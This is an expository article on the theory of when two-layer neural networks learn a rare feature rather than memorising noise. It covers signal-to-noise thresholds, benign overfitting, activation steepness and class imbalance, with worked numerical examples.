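# How sample size and signal strength determine whether a neural network learns a rare feature

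## Rare features, class imbalance and the signal-plus-noise model

A feature is a pattern in an input that helps determine the correct label, and a rare feature is one that only a few training examples contain. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical weights until their outputs match labelled examples, often handle rare features badly. Since about 2020, mathematical work has tried to determine when this happens. It depends mainly on how many examples contain the feature and how strong the feature is relative to the irrelevant detail around it.

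Suppose a large network is trained on 100 photographs, 50 of dogs and 50 of lions, and that 45 of the lions face the camera while five stand side-on. The network will usually learn to label all 100 correctly. But each photograph has a unique background, so the network can label the five side-on lions by memorizing their backgrounds. A network that does this will do no better than chance on a new side-on lion in front of a new background. *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also uses lions as an example. Frontal males with brown fur are its common, easy case, and lions in other poses and colours are its rare, hard one.

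The training error is the fraction of training examples that the network labels wrongly, and the test error is the same fraction on new examples. A network memorises an example when it fits it through details peculiar to that example. When a network fits its training data perfectly, researchers call the overfitting benign if the test error is still close to the best possible, and harmful if it stays a constant amount above that. A network can fail on a rare feature and still have a low overall test error. If 5% of new photographs show the rare view, and the network guesses on those but labels the rest correctly, its test error is only 2.5%. The same network's test error would be 25% if half the photographs showed the rare view.

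### A rare class and a rare feature

Class imbalance usually means that one label has few examples. In a set of 95 dogs and five lions, for instance, lions are a rare class. In the set of 50 dogs and 50 lions, neither label is rare, but a feature is rare within the lion class. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (2022) calls these class-wise and attribute-wise imbalance, and shows that attribute-wise imbalance can remain after class-wise imbalance is removed. In MSCOCO-Attribute, a collection of photographs with attribute labels, a few attributes still dominate after the classes are made equal in size.

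The usual remedies act on labels. Counting the labels reveals a rare class, and a developer can then collect more lions or give the existing ones more weight. Balancing the labels changes nothing in the 50-and-50 set. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* found that nearly all the existing methods it tested failed on attribute-wise imbalance, and *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-Center Loss* (2023) calls this kind of imbalance fundamentally harder than class-wise imbalance. The latter paper gives the example of a network that may associate the label "swan" with whiteness if almost all the swans in its training set are white. *Rethinking Class Imbalance in Machine Learning* (2023) lists another kind of imbalance, in which examples of the same class differ in difficulty. That would correspond roughly to a difference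 in signal strength in the model below.

### The data model

Most of the theory uses some version of a model from *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of two patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch holds the feature, or signal, yμ, where μ is a fixed vector, so examples with label +1 contain μ and examples with label −1 contain −μ. The other patch holds noise ξ, a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, unrelated to the label. The model is inspired by images cut into pieces, only some of which show the object.

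Cao and colleagues simplified the noise by removing its component along μ. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept that component and also flipped a small fraction of the labels, so the best possible test error equals that fraction.

The reversed sign is only a minor restriction, although it looks artificial because real classes such as dogs and lions are not opposites. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, note that if the two labels have separate features v₊ and v₋, their training procedure treats them just like plus and minus the single vector v₊ − v₋.

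The signal-plus-noise model represents a rare feature as a second vector, μ_r. Bu and colleagues give each example the common feature with probability 1 − p and the rare one with probability p, where p < 1/2, and make the two vectors orthogonal. Shen and colleagues allow any number of features with different frequencies. In their example, most cows face right, so the network learns the right-facing cow and memorises the few that face left.

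The following quantities recur throughout, here with values for a small worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of training examples | 100 |
| n_r | number of examples with the rare feature | 5 |
| p = n_r/n | share of examples with the rare feature | 0.05 |
| ‖μ‖ | length of the feature, or signal strength | 10 |
| σ | noise scale: standard deviation of each noise coordinate | 1 |
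| d | dimension: number of coordinates in a patch | 10,000 |
| SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d) | signal-to-noise ratio | 0.1 |

The SNR is the length of the feature divided by the typical length of the noise, and in this literature it is often far below 1. In a simulation by Bu and colleagues, d is 2,000 and σ is 1, so a noise patch has a length of about 45. The common feature has a length of 9 and the rare one has a length of 3, which gives SNRs of 0.2 and 0.07.

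### The network and its training

Kou and colleagues study a small convolutional network, and Bu and colleagues use the same one. "Convolutional" means that each neuron applies the same weights to every patch. A neuron has a weight vector w of d numbers. It multiplies w and a patch x coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, which gives the inner product w·x. If the result is positive the neuron outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero. This rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With m neurons for each label, the output of the network is

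f(x) = (1/m) Σ [ReLU(w₊·x₁) + ReLU(w₊·x₂)] − (1/m) Σ [ReLU(w₋·x₁) + ReLU(w₋·x₂)],

where the first sum runs over the neurons for label +1 and the second over those for label −1. The prediction is the sign of f(x). The network has two layers, but only the first one learns, because the factors +1/m and −1/m that make up the second stay fixed. Cao and colleagues use a variant in which the neuron raises its positive output to a power above 2.

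Training starts from small random weights and uses gradient descent to reduce the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), averaged over the n examples. Each step computes how the average loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss of one example is 0.69 when the output is zero and 0.007 when y·f(x) reaches 5. An example's contribution to each step is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), which falls from about 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 at y·f(x) = 5. An example that the network already fits well therefore has almost no influence on later steps.

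The inputs contain only features and noise patches, so each step changes a neuron's weights by a linear combination of the features and the training noise vectors ξ_1, …, ξ_n. Learning a feature means the weights grow along μ or μ_r, while memorising example i means they grow along ξ_i.

### Why a network can fit any example through its noise

Memorisation is easy in this model because of the geometry of random vectors with many coordinates. The squared length of a noise patch is the sum of the squares of d random numbers. Each square is σ² on average, so the squared length is about σ²d and the length is about σ√d. When d is large, chance deviations largely cancel in the sum. With d = 10,000 and σ = 1, the squared length is 10,000 give or take about 141, and the length is 100 give or take less than 1.

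The inner product of two different noise patches is a sum of d products that are as often negative as positive. It averages zero and has a typical size of σ²√d, or 100 in the example. Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine of about 0.01, so the patches are within about half a degree of perpendicular. For 100 examples, a lemma by Kou and colleagues implies that, with 99% probability, no two noise patches have an inner product above about 790, compared with 10,000 for a patch with itself.

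A weight vector can respond to one training example's noise and hardly at all to the noise in the others. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of weights that both fit the training data. The ReLU network can reproduce their comparison using two neurons, one for label +1 with weights w and one for label −1 with weights −w, because its output is then w·x₁ + w·x₂.

Suppose first that every example carries the same feature μ, and set w = μ. The feature patch contributes 100 with the correct sign and the noise patch contributes a random number of typical size 10, so the network classifies both training and new examples correctly. Now set w = y_1ξ_1 + … + y_nξ_n, the sum of all training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. On a training example, its own noise contributes 10,000 with the correct sign, while the other 99 noise vectors together contribute about 1,000 with a random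 sign. The training error is again zero. On a new example only the random contribution remains, so the prediction is close to a coin toss. Weights built this way would fit the training set just as well if its labels were random.

The lion case combines learning a feature with memorising noise. Let w be the common feature plus one hundredth of the sum of the labelled noise vectors of the five rare examples. A photograph with the common feature gets an output near 100 with the correct sign, whether or not it was in the training set. Each of the five rare training examples also gets about 100, from its own noise. A new example with the rare feature gets a random output of size about 10, because the common feature is at right angles to the rare one and the memorised noise does not recur.

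The same network can represent all of these weight vectors, so its size cannot determine which kind of solution it reaches. Shen and colleagues observe that this is why classical measures of model capacity fail to predict test error here. The theory has to track whether gradient descent makes the weights grow faster along the feature or along the noise.

The proofs also need a higher dimension d than this arithmetic suggests. If the unwanted inner products have random signs, they partly cancel, and d need only be much larger than n. But the weights come to depend on the noise during training, so the cancellation is hard to prove. In the worst case, all n terms have the same sign and add up to roughly nσ²√d, which is less than σ²d only if d exceeds n². Kou and colleagues therefore require d to be at least n² times logarithmic factors, a condition that the worked example with n = 100 does not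 quite meet. Shen and colleagues make a similar assumption but believe that d much larger than n would be enough.

### Descent from the multi-view model

The two-patch model simplifies one that Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) built in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* to explain why averaging several networks improves accuracy. They observe that an image usually offers several ways to recognise an object. Headlights, wheels or windows are each enough to identify a car, but a photograph from the front may not show the wheels. In their simplest version, there are two classes with two features each. In each class, 80% of the examples contain both features, which they call multi-view data, 10% contain only the first feature, and 10% contain only the second.

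A network trained on such data quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the examples. Those examples then stop influencing the weights. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the second feature, so the network memorises them through their noise. It ends up with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy. The full theorem covers data with many classes and many patches, including faint traces of other classes' features, and puts the test error between 0.49 and 0.51 times the share of single-view examples. Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning*, a plain-language account of this work, attributes the failure to learn the second feature to a lack of remaining training data rather than a lack of capacity.

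The feature that the network misses here appears in 90% of the examples in its class. It is rare only among the examples that the network has yet to fit. Later versions make some features rare in the data itself, by giving each example one feature and having the features occur at different frequencies.

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for multiple views in real images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they took an intermediate layer of a wide network and trained a new network on one eighth of its channels. Accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 80.1%, whereas a narrower network lost about five points. This is good evidence that images contain redundant features, but it has less bearing on whether networks memorise the leftover examples through anything resembling Gaussian noise.

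### What the model leaves out

The network has one trainable layer, and the feature appears whole in a single patch. A real network has to assemble the side view of a lion from edges, textures and parts over many layers. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the patches can stand for the output of earlier layers, but this assumes that the difficult step of composing the feature is already done. Other work partly extends these results. Bu and colleagues obtain similar results for data in which no linear rule separates the labels, and Shen and colleagues found in experiments on synthetic data that unequal feature frequencies also harm deeper convolutional networks.

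The model also idealises by assuming that common and rare features are at right angles. Fur looks much the same from the front and from the side, so training on frontal lions should also move the weights partly towards side-on lions. By excluding this effect, the model probably makes rare features look harder to learn than they are. The requirement on dimension is also far from ordinary practice. CIFAR-10, a standard test set for image classifiers, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so d is smaller than n, let alone n².

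The most contested assumption is that noise carries no information. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that the standard model predicts harmful overfitting on data with many atypical examples, whereas large networks rarely show it. They let the noise coordinates be correlated in a class-specific pattern, and recover the standard model as the special case without such patterns. With correlated noise, what a network memorises from one example can help it classify another of the same class. However, they study imbalance between classes, and they call an example long-tailed when its noise produces a large response in the trained network, which is not the same as carrying a rare μ_r.

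## How gradient descent learns a feature that every example carries

Suppose that all n training examples carry the same feature μ. Cao and colleagues introduced a way to follow what a single neuron learns from such data, and most later proofs use it. Each training step adds multiples of μ and of the noise vectors ξ_1, …, ξ_n to the neuron's weights, so after any number of steps the weights have the form

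w = w⁽⁰⁾ + jγ·μ/‖μ‖² + ρ_1·ξ_1/‖ξ_1‖² + … + ρ_n·ξ_n/‖ξ_n‖².

Here w⁽⁰⁾ stands for the random starting weights, and j is +1 or −1 depending on which label the neuron's output counts towards. This is the signal-noise decomposition, where γ is the signal coefficient and ρ_i is the noise coefficient of example i.

Dividing each vector by its squared length makes γ roughly equal to the inner product of w with jμ, and ρ_i roughly equal to the inner product of w with ξ_i. These approximations hold because the starting weights are small and the other vectors are nearly perpendicular. For example, a neuron for label +1 with γ = 2 outputs about 2 on the patch μ, regardless of the length of μ. Cao and colleagues preferred the coefficients to the inner products because the coefficients behave more simply. When all labels are correct, γ never decreases and each ρ_i moves in only one direction, whereas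 the inner product of w with ξ_i can go up and down.

### The two growth rates

Write g_i for 1/(1 + exp(y_i·f(x_i))), the factor that starts near 0.5 and shrinks as the network fits example i. With learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, gradient descent adds

(η/(nm)) · Σ g_i·j·y_i·[a_i·y_i·μ + b_i·ξ_i]

to the neuron's weights, where the sum runs over all n examples. The number a_i is 1 if the neuron gives a positive response to the feature patch of example i, and 0 otherwise. The number b_i does the same for the noise patch.

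The label appears twice in the feature term, and y_i·y_i = 1. Examples of both labels therefore move the weights in the same direction, jμ. In the noise term the label appears only once, so an example moves the neuron towards its noise if its label matches j and away from it otherwise. Collecting the terms gives the two growth rates:

γ increases by (η/(nm)) · ‖μ‖² · Σ a_i·g_i,

ρ_i increases by (η/(nm)) · ‖ξ_i‖² · b_i·g_i, if y_i = j.

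If y_i = −j, ρ_i becomes negative instead, but its magnitude stays small because the neuron soon stops responding to that noise patch and b_i drops to zero.

Example i changes γ much less than it changes its own noise coefficient, ρ_i. The ratio of the two changes is ‖μ‖²/(σ²d), the square of the SNR. But many examples contribute to γ and only example i contributes to ρ_i, so γ grows n·SNR² times as fast as any single ρ_i, up to a constant factor.

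In the worked example, n is 100, d is 10,000, σ is 1 and ‖μ‖ is 10. The network has m = 10 neurons per label, and the learning rate is 0.001. In an early step, each example raises its own ρ_i by 0.005 and raises γ by 0.00005, one hundredth as much. About half of the examples activate a given neuron through their feature patch, because half carry μ and half carry −μ. Together those 50 examples raise γ by 0.0025 per step, which is half the increase in each ρ_i.

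### Where the ReLU threshold comes from

A ReLU neuron has the same slope for every positive input, so early in training both coefficients grow at a steady rate. A noise coefficient reaches 1 after about nm/(ησ²d) steps, ignoring constants. At that point the outputs on the training examples are also of order 1, so the factors g_i start to fall and growth slows down. Over the same number of steps γ has increased by about η‖μ‖²/m per step, which brings it to

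γ ≈ n‖μ‖²/(σ²d).

Further training hardly changes this balance. Kou and colleagues prove that the sum of the positive noise coefficients, divided by γ, stays within constant factors of 1/SNR² throughout training. A neuron that responds to the noise patch of an example with the same label as the neuron keeps responding to it, and the growth of γ and of the noise coefficients depends on the same factors g_i. From then on, both coefficients grow only logarithmically.

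Whether this value of γ is large enough depends on how the network reacts to a new example. The noise patch of a new example is almost perpendicular to the memorised noise vectors, but not exactly so. Its inner product with w is random, with a standard deviation of σ times the length of w. The memorised part of w consists of up to n nearly perpendicular pieces, each of length about 1/(σ√d), so by Pythagoras its length is about √n/(σ√d). The new noise therefore disturbs the neuron's response by about

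σ · √n/(σ√d) = √(n/d).

The network classifies new examples well when γ is large compared with this disturbance. The ratio of the two is √n·‖μ‖²/(σ²√d), and its square is

n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d).

A longer feature changes the weights more at each step, and the changed weights then respond more strongly to it, so γ grows with ‖μ‖². Squaring the ratio of γ to the disturbance from memorised noise gives the fourth power, ‖μ‖⁴. The number of examples enters only to the first power because extra examples also add memorised noise. Four times as many examples make γ four times as large but double the disturbance, so the ratio doubles and its square grows fourfold.

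In the worked example, the expression equals 1 when ‖μ‖⁴ = 100, or ‖μ‖ is about 3.2. The noise patch has length 100, so a feature at the threshold is about 30 times shorter than the noise. The table uses the two-neuron network with weights w and −w, and sets the absolute value of every noise coefficient to exactly 1. The output on a new example is then γ with the correct sign, plus a normal random number with standard deviation 0.1.

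| ‖μ‖ | γ | γ divided by √(n/d) | n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 46% |
| 3.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | practically 0 |

The error falls quickly once the feature passes the threshold. Doubling ‖μ‖ multiplies n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) by 16, the same effect as using 16 times as many training examples.

At ‖μ‖ = 5, the network still fits its training examples mainly through their noise. Each example's own noise patch contributes about 1 to the network's output, while the feature contributes only 0.25. On a new example, the memorised noise contributes almost nothing, so the feature's 0.25 is enough to determine the output's sign. A ReLU network can therefore memorise every training example and still use the feature on new ones.

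### The theorem of Kou and colleagues

Kou and colleagues make this argument rigorous for data in which a small fraction of the labels are flipped. Their theorem holds with high probability over the training data and the starting weights. It states that gradient descent brings the training loss below any chosen ε in a number of steps proportional to nm/(ηεσ²d), up to logarithmic factors. The test error at that point depends on the signal strength:

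- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d, the test error is at most the flip rate plus exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d)).
- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d, the test error is at least the flip rate plus 0.1.

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ do not depend on n, d, σ or μ, but Kou and colleagues do not give their values. The theorem therefore determines how the threshold scales, but the figure of 3.2 could be off by a constant factor.

The proof of the lower bound reaches the same threshold by a different argument. Kou and colleagues construct a short vector v from the training noise and show that adding v to a new noise patch can change the network's output by more than the feature contributes. The length of v is about σ times √(n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d)), so below the threshold it is at most 0.06σ. A shift that small leaves the distribution of the noise almost unchanged. From this they conclude that noise outweighs the feature with probability at least 0.22.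 Such noise favours the wrong label about half the time, which produces the extra error of 0.1.

The theorem has several conditions. Leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors, the main ones are:

- The dimension d must be at least n² and at least n‖μ‖²/σ².
- The squared signal strength ‖μ‖² must be at least σ²·log(n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.
- The number of examples n and the number of neurons m must each be at least logarithmic in the other.
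- The flip rate, the starting weights and the learning rate must be small.

The second bound on d means that n·SNR² is below 1, so γ is still below order 1 when the noise coefficients reach order 1. The theorem therefore covers networks that fit their training data mostly by memorising. The bound on ‖μ‖ is needed because Kou and colleagues let the noise have a component along μ. Memorising the noise then gives the network a small random response to the feature itself, and γ can exceed that response only if ‖μ‖ is larger than σ.

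Together these conditions confine ‖μ‖ to a range. In the worked example, with δ = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the range is about 3 to 10, so the threshold of 3.2 is close to the lower end. The example shows how the quantities scale, but it is too small for the theorem to be very informative. With n = 1,000 and d = 100 million, the range is about 3.4 to 316 and the threshold is about 18.

### Flipped labels and balanced examples

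An example with a flipped label contains the feature with the wrong sign, so it reduces γ at each step. If a few such examples had much larger factors g_i than the rest, they could cancel the contribution of the correct majority. Kou and colleagues show that this does not happen, because the factors of any two examples stay within a constant ratio of each other. When the network memorises one example faster than the others, that example's noise coefficients and output become larger, its g_i falls, and the other examples catch up.

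The simulation suggests how large that constant might be. For ‖μ‖ = 5 and d = 100, the largest and smallest values of y_i·f(x_i) in the training set never differed by more than 6. Late in training, a difference of 6 would make one example count about 400 times as much as another, since exp(6) ≈ 403. The proof requires the ratio to be bounded, but the ratio may be far from 1.

Flipped labels may also limit how much a stronger feature can help. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) studies linear classifiers, which have no hidden neurons. Its bound on the test error keeps falling as the signal gets stronger when the labels are correct, but with flipped labels the bound stops depending on signal strength beyond a certain point. Lower bounds in a more specialised setting show the same change. This is plausibly because a classifier can fit a flipped example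 only if the noise it memorises from that example outweighs the feature. A stronger feature then requires more memorisation, and the disturbance this causes on new examples grows along with γ.

### Simulations with ReLU

Kou and colleagues tested the threshold on synthetic data with 20 training examples, 10% flipped labels and σ = 1. They trained networks with ten neurons per label for 100 steps, varying the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the signal strength from 1 to 11. They measured the test error for each combination on 1,000 new examples and present the resulting map as support for the theory. With ‖μ‖ = 5 and d = 100, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) equals 125, far above 1. In that case, the test error reached the optimum of 10% while the training loss approached zero.

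If the constant were 1, the threshold in this experiment would rise only from ‖μ‖ = 1.5 at the smallest dimension to 2.7 at the largest. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a boundary exists than that it follows the fourth power. The smallest dimensions also fall outside the theorem. With 20 examples, n² is 400, so they do not meet the condition on d even without its constants. The good result at d = 100 suggests that benign overfitting does not require this condition, although the proof uses it.

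### Why steeper activations have a different threshold

Cao and colleagues' result came first and applies to neurons that raise a positive input z to a power q greater than 2. The slope of this function is q·z^(q−1), which is tiny when z is close to zero. A neuron therefore learns a vector faster the more strongly it already responds to it, so an early lead grows.

Let u be a neuron's response to the feature. It starts at about σ₀‖μ‖, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. Leaving out constants, each step increases u by

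(η/m) · ‖μ‖² · u^(q−1).

Adding up these steps shows that u reaches order 1 after a time of about

T_signal ≈ m/(η · σ₀^(q−2) · ‖μ‖^q).

The response to the noise of example i follows the same kind of equation. It starts from a larger value, about σ₀σ√d, but only one of the n examples contributes to it. It reaches order 1 after about

T_noise ≈ n·m/(η · σ₀^(q−2) · (σ√d)^q).

The time to memorise the noise divided by the time to learn the feature is n·‖μ‖^q/(σ√d)^q, or n·SNR^q. If this ratio is well above 1, the network learns the feature before it can memorise the noise. If it is well below 1, the noise coefficients grow first.

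The kind of response that grows large first keeps the other close to its starting value. For q = 3 the equation has the solution u = u₀/(1 − t/T), where u₀ is the starting value and T is the time at which u would become very large. At t = T/2 the response has only doubled, and at t = 0.9T it is ten times its starting value, which is still small if u₀ is tiny. Once one kind of response reaches order 1, the network fits the training examples and the factors g_i fall, so little gradient remains to increase the slower response.

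Cao and colleagues prove both outcomes up to logarithmic factors. If n·SNR^q is large enough, γ reaches order 1, the noise coefficients stay near their starting scale, and the test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²) once the training loss is below ε. If n·SNR^q is small enough, the noise coefficients reach order 1, γ stays near its starting scale, and the test loss remains of constant order. The theorem does not cover the narrow band between these two conditions.

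The exponents differ because the two conditions compare the feature with different noise. With a steep activation, the feature has to reach order 1 before the noise of individual training examples does, or the network barely learns it. With ReLU, γ grows steadily alongside the noise coefficients and can stay far below them. It only has to exceed the response to new noise, which is about √(n/d) and usually much smaller than 1. The ReLU expression equals n·d·SNR⁴. If the SNR stays fixed, a higher dimension makes a ReLU network better on new examples, because new noise is closer to perpendicular to the memorised noise. If ‖μ‖ and σ stay fixed, a higher dimension lowers the SNR and makes the network worse on them.

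In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) analyze squared ReLU, the intermediate case where q is 2. The slope is then proportional to the response, so the responses to the feature and to the noise both grow exponentially. The feature's growth rate is proportional to ‖μ‖² and the noise's to σ²d/n, so n·SNR² determines which grows faster. They prove that when the SNR is below 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, gradient descent reaches a small training loss but has a test error of at least 0.24.

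The following thresholds for the worked example set all constants to 1.

| Activation | Early growth | Condition for learning | Smallest ‖μ‖ for n = 100, d = 10,000, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | steady | n‖μ‖⁴ above σ⁴d | 3.2 |
| Squared ReLU | exponential | n·SNR² above 1 | 10 |
| Cubed ReLU | faster than exponential | n·SNR³ above 1 | 22 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because when q = 3 the theorem of Cao and colleagues applies only if the dimension is at least m⁴n⁴. That is 10¹² for n = 100 and m = 10 neurons per label.

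Huang and colleagues also ran a simulation that helps judge the constants. With 200 examples, d = 2,000, ‖μ‖ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the value of n·SNR² is 1.6, which would slightly favour learning the feature if the constant were 1. Ordinary gradient descent still memorised the noise and did poorly on new examples. The ReLU expression n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) is about 26 for the same data, so a plain ReLU network might well have succeeded. In a second experiment, they varied n from 100 to 700 and the SNR from 0.03 to 0.10, and found that ordinary gradient descent failed when the SNR was below the order of 1/√n. That boundary would fall from an SNR of 0.1 at n = 100 to about 0.04 at n = 700.

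### Three meanings of "learned"

Saying that a network has learned a feature can mean that γ has grown, that γ outweighs the noise on new inputs, or that the training loss is close to zero. The theorems give examples in which one of these holds without another.

In the setting of Kou and colleagues, γ increases throughout training even if the feature is far too weak to be useful. In the worked example with ‖μ‖ = 1, it grows from 0 to about 0.01. Someone inspecting the weights could detect the feature, but the network would still mislabel 46% of new examples. Finding a feature in a network's weights therefore doesn't show that its predictions depend on that feature. This distinction matters less with the steep activations of Cao and colleagues, because γ either reaches order 1 or stays close to its starting scale.

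A training loss near zero cannot show which side of the threshold a network is on, because both of Kou and colleagues' bounds on the test error apply to networks with the same small training loss. The test error here depends only on how γ compares with the network's response to new noise.

A network can also learn a feature while its training loss stays high. Huang and colleagues studied label noise gradient descent, which makes new random flips at every step, changing each training label with a small probability. Once the network memorises an example, a flipped label produces a large gradient that partly undoes the memorisation, so the noise coefficients stop growing. The feature's coefficient combines contributions from all examples, most of which have correct labels at any step, and keeps growing exponentially. In their simulation with 10% flips, the training loss fluctuated around 0.5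 while accuracy on new examples rose steadily.

They prove that the test error of label noise gradient descent is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) in the same low-SNR setting where ordinary gradient descent fails. By their comparison, the method takes longer by a factor of about 1/(n·SNR²), so the weakest features take the most steps. They also trained VGG-16, a deep image classifier, on part of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the images' fine detail. Label noise gradient descent gave better test accuracy than ordinary training, and its advantage grew with the amount of added noise.

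### Labels that no linear rule can separate

In all of these results, the label is the sign of the inner product with μ, so a linear rule would suffice. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) uses an exclusive-or rule instead, so the label depends on whether two signs agree. For two perpendicular vectors a and b, examples with label +1 contain a + b or −a − b, and examples with label −1 contain a − b or −a + b. An input and its negative are then equally likely and have the same label, so every linear classifier is right only half the time.

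A ReLU network can still learn the rule because its neurons specialise. Among the neurons for label +1, those that start with a positive response to a + b strengthen that response, and the others come to respond to −a − b. Each of the four vectors appears in about a quarter of the examples, so the number of examples containing it is still proportional to n. Meng and colleagues obtain the same threshold as Kou and colleagues, which depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ⁴d, where ‖μ‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖². They note that earlier work had found the same condition for linear logistic regression on simpler data. In this model, the more complicated rule changes the constants but not how the required number of examples scales.

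The result requires the cosine of the angle between a + b and a − b to be below 1/2. If one of the vectors a and b is much longer than the other, a + b and a − b point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions, and examples of one label interfere with learning the other. The proof shows that no example has more than about twice the influence of another at any step, and this bound controls the interference only when the cosine is below 1/2.

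Meng and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for larger cosines. Its upper and lower conditions no longer meet, and neither depends on the number of examples, n. They attribute the missing n to the larger starting weights that this proof uses, and say they do not know whether a single condition covers all angles.

Their simulations are the best test of the ReLU threshold so far. They set the cosine to 0.8, flipped 10% of the labels, and varied either n or d together with ‖μ‖. With d fixed at 200 and n between 4 and 598, they plotted accuracy against n and σ⁴d/‖μ‖⁴. The lines of equal accuracy were straight, as expected if accuracy depended only on n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d). The same happened when they fixed n at 80 and varied d from 10 to 406. The first theorem does not cover a cosine of 0.8, and d was far below n² in almost all of these runs, so the scaling rule seems to hold well beyond the conditions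 under which anyone has proved it.

### Results that need fewer dimensions

Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, need d to be only a constant multiple of n, rather than greater than n². Their network uses leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, and is trained with the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for examples that the network fits by a sufficient margin.

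The proof bounds the length of the weights at the end of training, without following the coefficients over time. The weights are at most a constant factor longer than the shortest linear classifier that fits all the data with a fixed margin, which is enough to bound the test error.

The looser requirement on d comes with less precise thresholds. With n = 100, d = 10,000, ten flipped labels and constants set to 1, their results guarantee benign overfitting when the signal strength is above about 30 and harmful overfitting when it is below about 1. The ReLU threshold of 3.2 lies between the two. The comparison is rough because their data adds the feature and the noise together in one patch instead of putting them in separate patches.

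Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, drop the assumption that inputs are high-dimensional. Their inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension, and some of the neurons start out active only on small caps of that sphere. During training, these neurons form narrow spikes that fit the noise in individual labels, while the rest of the network learns the overall pattern. A new input rarely lands on a spike, so the memorisation does little harm even though the training inputs are not close to perpendicular. The result depends on this special initialisation, and it concerns noisy labels rather than a weak feature next to a noise patch.

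## When the whole class is rare: shifted decision boundaries and slower learning

When the label itself is rare, as with five lions among 95 dogs, the network faces two further obstacles. The decision boundary, which separates inputs the network labels as rare from those it labels as common, ends up too close to the rare class. The common class also supplies most of the gradient early in training, so a network can get worse on the rare class before it gets better. From here on, n_r is the number of training examples with the rare label, n_c the number with the common label, and p is still n_r/n.

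### Why the boundary moves

In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analyse linear classifiers, which compute a score w·x + b and predict the rare label if the score is positive. Changing the intercept b shifts the decision boundary without rotating it. Each input is a single vector, the sum of noise and a feature that is μ for the rare class and −μ for the common class.

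Their main subject is the max-margin classifier, also called a support vector machine, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges towards the same boundary whenever a linear rule can separate the training data. The theory can also describe the last layer of a deep network if a developer retrains only that layer on features from the earlier ones.

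The worked example, with n_r = 5, n_c = 95, d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10, shows how the boundary moves. Because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, the max-margin weights point roughly along half the difference between the two class averages. This vector contains μ and half the averaged noise from each class. The average of five noise vectors has a squared length of about 2,000, and the average of 95 has a squared length of about 105, so the weights have a length of about √(100 + 2,000/4 + 105/4) ≈ 25. With the intercept at zero, the typical scores are as follows.

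| Example | From the feature | From its own noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, in the training set | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Common, in the training set | −100 | −53 | −153 |
| Rare, new | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Common, new | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Each of the 5 rare training examples makes up a fifth of its class average, while each of the 95 common ones makes up 1/95, so a rare example's own noise counts 19 times as much. The max-margin rule puts the boundary halfway between the two training classes, at a score of about 474. New rare examples score about 100, give or take 25, so the classifier labels practically all of them as common, even though it labels all 100 training examples correctly.

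The weights separate the classes well. If the boundary were at zero, new examples of each class would lie four standard deviations from it on average, and the error would be about 0.003%.

The 95 common examples all contain −μ, but a classifier with a free intercept cannot learn the direction of μ from them alone. It has to learn how the classes differ, so noise in the smaller class's average carries over into its weights.

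### Distorted scores on the training set

Lyu and colleagues also work out the distribution of scores when n and d grow in proportion. They scale the weights to length 1 and set σ = 1. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between w and μ. Scores of new examples then follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean ρ‖μ‖ + b for the rare class or −ρ‖μ‖ + b for the common class. The intercept b is negative, which brings the rare class closer to the boundary at zero. The rare class's error is Φ(−ρ‖μ‖ − b), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z.

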